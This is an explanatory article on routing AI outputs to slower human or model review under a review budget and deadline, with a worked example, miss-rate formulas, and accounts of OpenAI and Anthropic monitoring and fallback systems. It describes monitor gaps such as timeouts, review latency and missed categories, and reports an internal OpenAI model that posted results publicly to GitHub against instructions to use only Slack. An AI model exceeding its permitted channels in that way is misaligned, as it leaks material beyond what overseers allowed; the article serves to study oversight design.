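# Sending AI outputs to slower checks under a review budget and a time limit

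## The decision, the running example and what counts as a missed harm

In AI monitoring, deferral means sending some of a system's outputs to a slow, careful check and using a quick automatic score to decide the rest. An output is anything the system produces that could do harm once it takes effect, such as an answer to a user, a block of code, or a command that a software agent is about to run. Operators defer because they cannot check every output carefully. Social media platforms faced the same problem earlier with posts written by people. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer per month.

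For every output, the system computes a fast score, which takes few resources and estimates how likely the output is to be harmful. Depending on the score, the system releases the output, blocks it, or defers it to the slower check, an examination by a larger model or a person that takes more resources and is usually more accurate. The review budget limits the number or share of outputs, or the reviewing minutes, that the slower check can take in a period. Each deferred output also has a deadline. If the slower check has not examined the output by then, the system applies a default and either releases or blocks it.

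Google has deployed a version of this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose fast score comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model being monitored. The system screens users' prompts for cyberattack requests, rather than the model's outputs, but its rule has the same three branches. It passes prompts that score at or below a low threshold, flags those at or above a high threshold, and has a prompted language model decide the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding the middle 8% of cases, the pair made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. An operator can usually run more copies of a language model when traffic rises, but cannot expand a team of human reviewers in the same way. This limit causes much of the difficulty in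 what follows.

Machines that can decline to decide are much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, designed a character reader that could reject inputs and sought the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) added an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between errors and rejections. Computer vision made cascades well known. A cascade is a chain of checks, each using more resources than the last, in which only some items go on to the next check. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, built a face detector of 38 stages whose small early classifiers discarded most of an image, and they noted that an earlier detector by Rowley and colleagues had a similar fast-then-slow design. Research on rejection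 assigned a fixed penalty to each rejected case and ignored whoever had to handle it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer, in which the model also takes into account how good the next decision-maker is on each kind of case. For example, if a doctor is even worse than the model at spotting unpigmented melanomas, the model should decide those cases itself, however unsure it is. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) places two-model cascades in the same family of methods. Queues entered this research last, and Lykouris and Weng knew of no earlier work on learning to defer that had considered limited reviewing capacity.

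### The running example

Consider a service that produces 100,000 outputs a day, of which 200 are harmful. The fast score sorts them into four bands.

| Band | Outputs a day | Harmful outputs | Harmful share of the band | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 100 | 20% | defers |
| B | 1,500 | 50 | 3.3% | defers |
| C | 8,000 | 30 | 0.38% | releases |
| D | 90,000 | 20 | 0.02% | releases |

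Five reviewers are on duty around the clock, and each output takes 3 minutes to review. One reviewer finishes 20 outputs an hour, so the team finishes 100 an hour, or 2,400 a day. The day's deferrals, bands A and B, total 2,000 outputs, which leaves room for 400 more. To read everything, the service would need 209 reviewers on duty at a time.

The fast score in this example is good. The 2% of outputs it ranks highest contain 75% of the harm, and a reviewer who checks them finds a harmful output about once in 13 cases, compared with once in 500 in a random sample. The score is still far too imprecise to act on alone. Blocking all of band A would stop 100 harmful outputs, but also 400 harmless ones.

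A check's catch rate is the share of harmful outputs reaching it that it stops. The reviewers in the example have a catch rate of 80%, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, not an estimate of how real reviewers perform. They also block some harmless outputs. A check's false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags or blocks. Bands A and B hold 1,850 harmless outputs, so each percentage point in the reviewers' false-positive rate adds between 18 and 19 wrongly blocked outputs a day.

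### Three ways to miss a harmful output

The miss rate is the share of all harmful outputs that take effect. In the example, a harmful output can take effect because the fast score ranked it low and the system never sent it to a reviewer, because the system sent it but released it when the deadline passed without a review, or because a reviewer examined it and approved it.

Three quantities are enough to add these losses up. Let d be the share of harmful outputs that the system defers, q the share of those deferred harmful outputs that time out, and s the reviewers' catch rate. The harm never sent is then 1 − d. The harm sent but timed out is d × q. What remains, d × (1 − q), reaches a reviewer, who passes a fraction 1 − s of it. The sum is the miss rate:

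M = (1 − d) + d[q + (1 − q)(1 − s)]

Bands A and B hold 150 of the 200 harmful outputs, so d is 0.75. If nothing times out, the 50 harmful outputs in bands C and D go out without a review, and reviewers pass 20% of the 150 they examine, which is 30. The service then misses 80 of the 200, or 40%.

The share of harm missed is this high, despite a good score, spare capacity and reviewers who are right about four in five harmful outputs, because the share stopped is a product of three fractions. The formula simplifies to M = 1 − d(1 − q)s, and here d(1 − q)s = 0.75 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.6. If all three fractions were 80%, the stages together would stop only 51% of the harm.

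The symbol q is the share of harmful deferred outputs that time out. It can differ from the share for all deferred outputs if, say, reviewers take the highest scores first. The catch rate s is an average over the harmful outputs that reviewers reach. The formula assumes that the system blocks nothing on the fast score alone. If it blocked a share b of the harm that way, the share released without being deferred would fall from 1 − d to 1 − b − d. The formula also assumes that the system releases outputs still unreviewed at the deadline. If it blocks them instead, late harmful outputs do no damage and the miss rate becomes (1 − d) + d(1 − q)(1 − s). But late harmless outputs stay blocked too, and in bands A and B harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by about twelve to one.

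Published work tends to cover one or two of these losses and assume the others don't occur, so a guarantee may not cover all the missed harm. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, control the expected number of AI errors that nobody audits, divided by the expected number of all errors. They assume that the auditor corrects every error and that there is no queue, so in the running example their quantity is 1 − d, or 25%. A designer could meet a 25% target on that measure and still miss 40% of the harm. Lykouris and Weng split the loss into a part from posts that never get a review and a part from posts that wait for one, but they also assume that reviewers are always right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, notes that evaluations of deferral commonly assume a perfect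 reviewer, and then drops that assumption. In its simulation, decisions were 92.7% accurate with no review. Deferring to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered accuracy to 91.3%. Review helped only when the reviewer was right 95% of the time, which raised accuracy to 93.6%.

In the running example, the miss rate cannot get worse in this way. Every unreviewed output goes out, so review can only catch more of the harmful ones. Poor reviewers would do damage by blocking harmless outputs. A low miss rate can therefore be misleading without a false-positive rate, because reviewers who blocked everything would have a catch rate of 100%.

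### What a better score, more staff and better reviewers each change

The three obvious investments act on different parts of the formula. A better fast score raises d. Suppose retraining moves 20 harmful outputs from band C up to band B and 20 harmless ones from B down to C, so the reviewers' workload stays the same. The number of harmful outputs never sent to review falls from 50 to 30. Reviewers now see 170 harmful outputs and pass 34 of them, so the total missed drops from 80 to 64. The gain is 16 rather than 20 because reviewers miss a fifth of the additional harmful outputs they receive.

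How far d can rise depends on why the score went wrong. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two conditions under which a model should abstain. One is ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer from the features it has, either because harmful and harmless cases have overlapping features or because the model is too simple. The other is novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. More training data of the same sort often does little to reduce ambiguity. Novel cases are the greater worry for a monitor, since the survey counts deliberately misleading inputs among them, and a new kind of attack may well get a low score with no sign that the score is unreliable.

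If better reviewers raised the catch rate s to 90%, they would pass 15 harmful outputs instead of 30. The total missed would fall to 65, nearly the same gain as from the better score. Even with perfect reviewers, 50 harmful outputs would still get through because they were never sent for review. Later stages cannot recover what an early filter discards. Viola and Jones made the corresponding point about face detection when they called the early filter's false-negative rate the key measure of such a design.

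Extra staff affects the miss rate through q, so while nothing times out, adding a sixth reviewer doesn't change it. If a tenth of the deferred harm did time out, the system would release 15 harmful outputs unseen and reviewers would pass 27 of the other 135. With the 50 that were never deferred, the total missed would be 92. Enough extra staff to clear the delay would bring it back to 80. Extra staff can also raise d, but only if the operator lowers the threshold for deferral at the same time. To read band C as well, the service would need at least 21 reviewers on duty instead of five, and they would have almost no slack. Missed harm would then fall from 80 to 56 outputs a day.

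### Coverage and selective risk

Much of the literature on rejection instead reports coverage and selective risk, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) define formally in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system decides without deferral, and selective risk is the error rate among those outputs. In their experiments, which were on image recognition, they could guarantee an error of 2% on a standard test, with 99.9% confidence, while the classifier answered almost 60% of the cases.

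In the running example, the system decides 98,000 of 100,000 outputs on the fast score, so coverage is 98%. It releases all 98,000, and 50 of them are harmful, which gives a selective risk of 0.05%. Those 50 outputs are a quarter of all the harm the service produces. When harm is this rare, selective risk hardly separates good designs from bad ones. Even a system that released every output without review would have a selective risk of only 0.2%. Another 98,000 harmless outputs a day in band D would also halve the selective risk without stopping any more harmful ones. Selective risk is a reasonable measure when errors are common and each decision matters about equally, but a measure of missed harm has to divide by the number of harmful outputs.

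### Three meanings of a review budget

A budget of 2,400 reviews a day can mean at least three things, and a rule that respects one of them may break another.

The review budget may be a limit on the average. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, define it as the expected share of inputs that the system sends to a more expensive model, which would be 2.4% in the running example. They set the threshold on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the designer holds back from training and uses to set or certify a threshold. In their experiments, the expected share stays within the target with 90% confidence. They contrast this with an earlier method that collects a batch and always sends on a fixed number of inputs from it. That method needs the whole batch before it can route anything, and it uses the full allowance even where the expensive model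 would not help. Their own rule uses an estimate of the value of review, which is the expected improvement in the decision on an output if the slower check examines it, and can leave part of the budget unused. An average is a sensible budget for computing costs, but it doesn't limit how many outputs are sent for review in any particular hour.

For human reviewers, the hourly load matters more than the daily total. Suppose 1,000 of the day's 2,000 deferred outputs arrive between noon and two o'clock. The reviewers get through 200 in that time, and the remaining 800 would take eight more hours even if nothing else came in. The queue is far too long even though the day's total is well within budget. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends a maximum sustainable load per reviewer, per level of risk and per time period. When the load exceeds that maximum, the operator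 must slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

A budget may also be a fixed total that the operator can use at any time until it runs out. A prepaid allowance of 72,000 calls to an expensive model over a thirty-day month has the same daily average as the five reviewers, but an operator could use 10,000 of them on one bad day and fewer on the others. Unused reviewer time can't be saved this way. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which all the posts arrive while no reviewer is working, and the reviewers come on duty only after the posts have reached the end of their lives. If capacity is counted as one total, it is ample and the best achievable loss works out at zero, even though no post can be reviewed in time. Requiring capacity to match arrivals in every period would be too strict, because an output can wait a little, so they count capacity over windows of intermediate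 length. For a designer with a deadline, the natural window is about as long as the deadline.

### What the operator can see

The harmful counts in the table of bands are known only because the example is invented. A real operator works under selective feedback, which means learning the true label only for outputs that were reviewed. Several fields have studied this problem under different names. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), on predicting heart disease, traces it in medicine to 1983, when Begg and Greenes studied the bias that arises when a diagnostic test is judged only on patients whom doctors had selected for a definitive test. Learning theorists call it apple tasting, and *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) describes the basic set-up, in which the learner finds out the truth about an item only after predicting a particular one of the two possible answers.

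At the end of a day in the running example, the operator's log contains 2,000 reviewed outputs. Reviewers have marked 120 of them as harmful and blocked them. Another 30 harmful outputs appear in the log as harmless, and 98,000 outputs have no label. The miss rate calculated from this log alone is zero, because every output marked as harmful was blocked, but the true miss rate is 40%.

Labels also come late, because each output waits in a queue before it is reviewed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that must learn under both constraints how far to trust a language model's confidence. The paper judges a learning rule by its regret, the extra loss it incurs compared with the best rule that knew the unknown quantities from the start. It also warns that if early reviews make some confidence level look safer than it is, the system stops deferring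 outputs at that level and so stops collecting the labels that would correct the mistake.

The solution is to review some outputs that do not seem to need it. Gibbs and colleagues audit a small random fraction of the outputs that their threshold would otherwise let through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes planting known-bad outputs among the real ones to measure what reviewers catch, which gives an estimate of s. Estimating d is harder when harm is rare. If the five reviewers used all 400 of their spare daily reviews on a random sample from bands C and D, they would find a harmful output about once every six days.

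## Checking before release, during generation or afterwards

In the running example, a reviewer needs three minutes to examine an output. The designer must first choose what happens during those three minutes, because that choice sets the deadline and limits what the operator can promise about harm. The system can hold the output until the check ends, check the text while the user reads it, release the output and review it later, or give the user a safer substitute.

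| Arrangement | What the user waits for | Harm possible before the check acts | Outputs it suits | What the operator can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold until checked | The whole check | None | Irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions | No deferred output takes effect without approval, if the system blocks at the deadline |
| Check during streaming | Little or nothing | Whatever the user has already read | Long chat replies | A limit on how much text follows the point where the check recognises harm |
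| Release, then review | Nothing | Everything the output does until someone stops it | Reversible actions and slow-acting harm | A limit on how long harm continues, in the cases the reviewer catches |
| Substitute a safer answer | A second attempt at the answer | Whatever the substitute can do | Questions a weaker model can answer usefully | Flagged requests get no more help than the weaker model can give |

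### Holding the output

The miss-rate formula assumes that the system holds deferred outputs until they are reviewed, because a reviewer can prevent all of the harm from an output only by blocking it before release. Even then, the system guarantees only that a reviewer approved each deferred output it releases, and the reviewers in the example approve one in five harmful outputs.

For an agent, the guarantee also depends on the software that carries out its actions. That software must block a held action until a reviewer approves it, and the agent must not be able to change this setting. The action that runs must also be the one the reviewer approved. If a reviewer approves the deletion of an empty folder and files arrive in it during the wait, the agent will delete files the reviewer never saw.

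Holding actions until they are checked delays the job. If an agent acts every 10 seconds and 2% of its actions are deferred, the same share as in the running example, it works for 500 seconds between deferrals and then waits at least three minutes for a reviewer. The job therefore takes at least 36% longer, even if a reviewer is always free. A language model that finished the check in five seconds would add only 1%. Holding every action for a human would turn each 10 seconds of work into at least 190. It is therefore practical to hold only a few kinds of action for a person, and the obvious candidates are those that can't be undone, such as sending money or publishing a document.

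### Cutting off text as it streams

Chat services usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. A check can run at the same time and stop the reply part-way, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes for Claude models. The user hardly waits. Human reviewers can't work this way, because most replies would be complete long before a three-minute review was.

The amount of harmful text a reader sees before a check stops the output depends on the model's writing speed and the check's delay. If a model writes 50 words a second and the check takes two seconds, about 100 more words appear after the text becomes recognisably harmful. Stopping the output there is useful when the harm builds up over a long answer, such as a set of instructions that doesn't work without its last steps, but it helps little when a single sentence causes the harm.

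Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, tells them to discard any partial output when a refusal arrives mid-stream. A program can do that, but a person may already have read the text. The guide also covers cases where a second model takes over from one that has declined part-way. If the developer asked for a streamed reply, the text already sent stays in place and the second model continues from it. If the developer asked for the whole reply at once, the response leaves out the partial text and the second model starts afresh. The check is the same in both cases, but the second setting in effect holds the output.

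Agents need more care because their output may include requests to run tools. If an application runs each tool as soon as the request appears, it may act before a check cuts off the stream. The cut-off then prevents later steps but does not reverse the one already taken. It is better to hold an agent's actions until the check on them is complete, though its text can stream freely.

### Releasing first and reviewing later

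When review happens after release, outputs take effect without waiting for it, and the deadline limits how long a harmful one can go on doing damage. If review comes 30 minutes after an action, an agent that acts every 10 seconds will have taken 180 more actions by then. In general, if an agent acts every a seconds and is stopped L seconds after a harmful action, it takes about L/a further actions in between. L includes the time to notice the problem, review it and make the agent stop.

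The bound applies only when the reviewer recognises the harm. If the reviewer approves a harmful action, the agent carries on and no limit applies.

The miss rate is also the wrong measure for this arrangement, because every harmful output takes effect and the miss rate is therefore 100%. The duration of harm is more informative. Suppose the 200 harmful outputs in the running example are website posts that do damage for as long as they stay up, and that undetected posts stay up for 24 hours. With no review, total exposure is 4,800 hours. If reviewers examine bands A and B half an hour after release and take down the 120 harmful posts they recognise, those posts account for 60 hours and the 80 missed ones for 1,920. Exposure falls by 59%. Reviewing after 15 minutes would save only another 30 hours, while raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% would save about 350. Accuracy therefore matters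 much more than speed for slow-acting harm like this, although the reverse is true for an agent that can do all its damage in ten minutes.

Undoing an output is also harder than stopping it, because the operator has to reverse whatever other people have done with it in the meantime. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was instructed to post results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but it published them as a proposed code change on the public site GitHub. OpenAI closed the proposal quickly, but other contestants had already read it and used the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The consequences were mild because the model had published only a better training recipe. If it had leaked a password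 or a customer's medical file, deleting the original would not have removed the copies either.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI's monitoring of the agents its staff use is a well-documented example of checking outputs afterwards, and the company has changed it several times in 2026. In March it described a system in which a language model read the full record of its internal coding agents' work, including their reasoning and tool use. The system covered 99.9% of that traffic and sent more serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

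The human workload was small. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported that over five months the system monitored tens of millions of records of agents at work and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. This is about seven moderate alerts a day, compared with 2,000 daily deferrals in the running example, so reviewers could meet a 30-minute target without much of a queue. None of the real conversations reached the highest severity level. The site also noted that a faster monitor could eventually allow checks before the agent acts.

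By July, OpenAI had given one group of agents a monitor that could intervene. After the GitHub episode and others like it, the company suspended internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session, because steps that are each acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested it by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The evidence is limited, since OpenAI used few cases and notes that a replayed model does not always repeat its misbehaviour.

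In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a stricter procedure, in which automatic checks begin with probes and pass concerns up to more powerful investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing a concern. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It requires this monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools during evaluations or training by trial and error. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automatic layers before the human response.

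OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the latest addition, a central system that makes stopping faster. It is connected to every research job that runs a model, and it halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An agent acting every 10 seconds would take three more actions in that time. But the decision itself may come long after the harmful act. If the August procedure and the new system each used all the time allowed, an hour and 35 seconds would pass between the first sign of trouble and the halt, enough for 363 actions. Nearly all of that delay comes from alerting and deciding, so halting jobs even faster would barely shorten it.

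A rule that needs no human decision removes most of the delay in stopping a job. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection and stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. This works because reaching the internet is a well-defined event that should never happen in such a job. Deciding whether a piece of code is malicious usually takes more judgement.

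Isolation also makes the remaining delay less dangerous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, combines monitoring with sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. If all 363 actions take place inside a sandbox, the operator can usually discard the sandbox. But if the agent has access to live customer accounts, an operator relying on later review accepts whatever the agent does in that hour.

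### Substituting a weaker model's answer

Anthropic took a different approach when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model was more capable than any the company had made generally available, and Anthropic judged that its skills in areas such as hacking could do serious damage. Anthropic therefore used automatic classifiers to detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

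The weaker model's answer is final, and no slower check determines whether the classifier was right. Anthropic can tolerate many false alarms because each one harms the user less than a refusal would. In the running example, the users whose requests produced the 400 harmless outputs in band A would get a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries diverted, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, and biology-related diversions fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic also checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research requests. The 85% figure counts diversions, so it can't establish how many harmful requests get through.

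The guarantee depends on the substitute model being weak in the relevant subject. Anthropic now chooses the substitute by subject. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 for biology and chemistry requests and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The substitute model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Requests the classifiers miss still go to the stronger model.

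Users wait a little longer for the first words of a substitute answer because they also wait through the attempt that the classifier stopped. To avoid this delay on every turn, the developer service can keep a record of the switch for about an hour and send later requests in the conversation straight to the weaker model. Harmless follow-up questions then get weaker answers too.

Users also need to know about the switch to a weaker model, because someone who asks for a security review of their code could otherwise trust a clean result too much. Fable 5's limit on requests to help develop advanced language models was at first invisible. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limit visible and that flagged requests would openly fall back to Opus 4.8.

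Agents can also fall back on reversible actions. An agent can save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or change a copy of a database instead of the live one. It can then keep working while a reviewer decides whether to allow the irreversible step.

### What to do at the deadline

If nobody has examined a held output in time, the system can release it, block it or replace it with a safer substitute. The designer should choose the default in advance for each kind of output.

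Releasing an unreviewed output at the deadline is defensible when any harm would be small or easy to reverse and delay has a serious downside. For example, a comment on a busy forum is worthless a day later, and a moderator can still take it down after it is posted. The output should stay in the review queue after release so that a late review can limit how long any harm lasts. Releasing at the deadline is much harder to defend for an irreversible action, because a busy hour would be enough to let it through unchecked.

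Blocking suits irreversible actions when waiting does little damage. Under OpenAI's August procedure, teams likewise need a reason to let an activity continue after an alert, and they pause it when in doubt. However, the activity continues during the 30 minutes they have to decide, so the pause prevents only later actions. Stopping can also do harm. An agent interrupted halfway through moving a database may leave neither copy usable, so the designer has to give it safe points to stop.

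A fallback is the better default when a weaker answer is still useful and the substitute is safe enough to release without the slower check. But it needs spare capacity when the main system is under heavy load, and Anthropic warns developers to reserve enough for the refusals they expect. The system also needs a default for when the fallback is unavailable. In Anthropic's developer service, if the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal.

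The default also applies when the check fails. OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room fails. A system that treats no response from the checker as approval would release every deferred output while the checker was down.

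## Choosing outputs by the fast score alone

After deciding when the slower check takes place, the operator needs a rule for choosing which outputs to send. The simplest rule uses only the fast score. Researchers who study classifiers call this selective classification. The classifier decides the cases on one side of a score threshold and passes on the rest. Chow explains where to set the threshold.

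### Chow's rule

Let p be the probability that an output is harmful. Suppose that releasing a harmful output costs $20, blocking a harmless one also costs $20, and a review costs $1 (three minutes of a reviewer's time at $20 an hour). Releasing the output then costs 20p on average, and blocking it costs 20(1 − p). Without a review, the system should take the cheaper option, so the expected cost is 20 × min(p, 1 − p). A review is worthwhile when that exceeds $1, which happens when p is between 5% and 95%.

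More generally, if every error has a loss of 1 and every deferral has a loss of c, the system should defer when p is between c and 1 − c. If c is above one half, it should never defer, because the more likely of the two answers is wrong at most half the time. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities. When c is 0.2, for example, any p above 0.8 leads to the same decision, so the score has to be accurate only near c and 1 − c.

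Under these assumptions, the service in the running example would review band A, where 20% of outputs are harmful, and release band B, where 3.3% are, so half of all harmful outputs would go out unreviewed. But treating a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad doesn't fit most monitoring, because a missed harm is usually far worse.

Let a missed harm cost H and a false alarm cost F. Releasing now costs pH on average, blocking now costs (1 − p)F, and the system should defer when both exceed c:

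c/H < p < 1 − c/F

Only the lower limit depends on H. If H rises from $20 to $200 while F stays at $20, the lower limit falls from 5% to 0.5% and the upper limit stays at 95%. The most expensive outputs to decide without review are those whose chance of being harmful is F/(F + H), which falls from 50% to about 9%.

| Band | Chance of harm | Average cost of releasing | Average cost of blocking | Cost of deferring | Cheapest choice |
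|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | $40.00 | $16.00 | $1.00 | defer |
| B | 3.3% | $6.67 | $19.33 | $1.00 | defer |
| C | 0.38% | $0.75 | $19.93 | $1.00 | release |
| D | 0.02% | $0.04 | $20.00 | $1.00 | release |

These prices lead to the design in the running example. Reviewing all of band C would cost $8,000 a day and prevent at most $6,000 of harm.

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every harmful output. If they catch only 80%, deferring an output in band A costs about $9, because reviewers pass a fifth of the harmful outputs and each of those costs $200. Deferral is still the cheapest choice there, but the extra cost from missed harmful outputs varies from one output to another, and a single price per deferral ignores this. Rules based on the value of review take it into account.

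A fixed price also doesn't account for reviewers' capacity. If a missed harm cost $300, the lower limit would be 0.33% and band C would qualify for review. The service would then defer 10,000 outputs a day to reviewers who can handle 2,400.

### A price, a cap on error or a cap on deferrals

Many operators would struggle to put a dollar figure on a missed harm. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways to state the problem, two of which need no price for deferral. The operator can set a price per deferral and minimise the total cost. It can cap the selective risk, which is the average loss on the cases it doesn't defer, and defer as few cases as possible. Or it can set a minimum coverage, which caps deferrals, and minimise the selective risk.

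They proved that the same kind of rule is best for all three problems. The system calculates each output's conditional risk, which is the expected cost of deciding that output now, and defers the outputs whose risk is above a threshold. Only the method for setting the threshold differs between the problems.

If all errors are equally serious, a rule is optimal only if every output it defers has at least as high a chance of error as every output it decides. Suppose a rule decides an output with a 3% chance of error and defers one with a 1% chance. Swapping the two would lower the expected number of errors without changing the number of deferrals.

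Outputs exactly at the threshold may need a random draw. In the running example, reviewers have 400 reviews to spare after bands A and B, and the 8,000 outputs in band C all have the same score. The best the system can do is defer each of them with a probability of 5%, which on average meets the cap and sends reviewers another 1.5 harmful outputs a day. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which allocates reviews of automated judgements, instead draws tied cases at random until the budget is full, which meets the cap exactly. If the system applies a penalty per deferral instead of a cap, no draw is needed, because deferring and not deferring are equally good at the threshold.

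A cap on error can require more reviews than the team can do. Suppose the operator wanted a selective risk of at most 0.03%. The system could release band D and about 2,000 outputs from band C, but would have to defer the other 6,000 in band C and all of bands A and B. That comes to roughly 8,000 reviews a day, more than three times the team's capacity. When the number of reviewers is fixed, it is more natural to cap deferrals.

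This method also requires the least of the score, which only has to put outputs in the right order. Geifman and El-Yaniv similarly noted that neural networks' confidence scores can rank cases well without being accurate probabilities.

### The risk-coverage curve

Each threshold gives a coverage and a selective risk. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve, the standard plot for a selective classifier. The running example has four points on this curve.

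| Bands released without review | Coverage | Selective risk | Unreviewed harm as a share of all outputs | Unreviewed harm as a share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 90% | 0.022% | 0.02% | 10% |
| C and D | 98% | 0.051% | 0.05% | 25% |
| B, C and D | 99.5% | 0.101% | 0.10% | 50% |
| All four | 100% | 0.200% | 0.20% | 100% |

Selective risk is low in every row because harm is rare. To get from selective risk to the share of harm that goes unreviewed, the operator also needs the overall rate of harm:

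share of harm never reviewed = coverage × selective risk ÷ overall rate of harm

With 98% coverage, this gives 0.98 × 0.051% ÷ 0.2%, or 25%. This result is 1 − d in the miss-rate formula, so it excludes reviewers' mistakes and timeouts. An operator who reports only selective risk and coverage omits the number needed to interpret them.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, measure the last column of the table directly, as the share of wrong answers that a limited review queue leaves unexamined. Half of the 720 answers in their benchmark were wrong and the budget covered 144 reviews, so even a perfect ranking would have left 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. In the running example, by contrast, the 2,400 daily reviews are 12 times the number of harmful outputs, so a perfect ranking would send every harmful output to a reviewer, and any that go unreviewed are missed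 because of errors in the ranking.

A system can also have low selective risk simply because it decides few cases, which is why Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, certify selective risk together with coverage, the share of cases decided. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give an example with two language models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%. But the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about, so a fair comparison has to hold coverage fixed.

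Researchers often reduce the whole curve to the area under it, which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. A service that can review at most 2.4% of its outputs always operates at a coverage of 97.6% or more, so most of that average is irrelevant to it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the area also gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. When they replaced selective risk with undetected errors as a share of all cases, the measure in the fourth column of the table, the ranking of methods changed substantially on five of six datasets. For a monitor, it is simpler to compare scores at the coverage the review budget allows.

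### Training a model to abstain, or adding a threshold afterwards

In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) tried to improve the curve by training one network both to classify images and to abstain, for a coverage chosen in advance. At 80% coverage on a standard set of small photographs, its error was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network with a threshold on its confidence. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that SelectiveNet does better when plain confidence replaces its own selection output, so the trained selector matters less than it first seemed.

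Work on language models has found a similar result. Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained to say when it doesn't know with an ordinary model that had a separate confidence threshold. With a weak confidence score, about 59% of the answers the threshold withheld were wrong. With a stronger score, based on whether repeated answers agree in meaning, about 85% were wrong, practically the same as for the model trained to abstain. That model's remaining advantage came from giving better answers. A model trained purely for accuracy, with a threshold added afterwards, had an average error 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than models given three kinds of abstention training, at the same coverage.

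A separate threshold is also easier to adjust. For example, an operator can raise it on a day when two reviewers are ill. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that retraining one model that could abstain with different rewards hardly changed how often it answered.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, applied a version of Chow's rule to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model. The system shows an answer only if the answer's estimated chance of being right exceeds a required level. On a set of trivia questions, using a trained selector instead of the model's own calibrated confidence raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among the answers shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, without refitting, the selector still beat the model's own confidence, but under the paper's scoring rule it did worse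 than a system that never answered.

### How the score goes wrong

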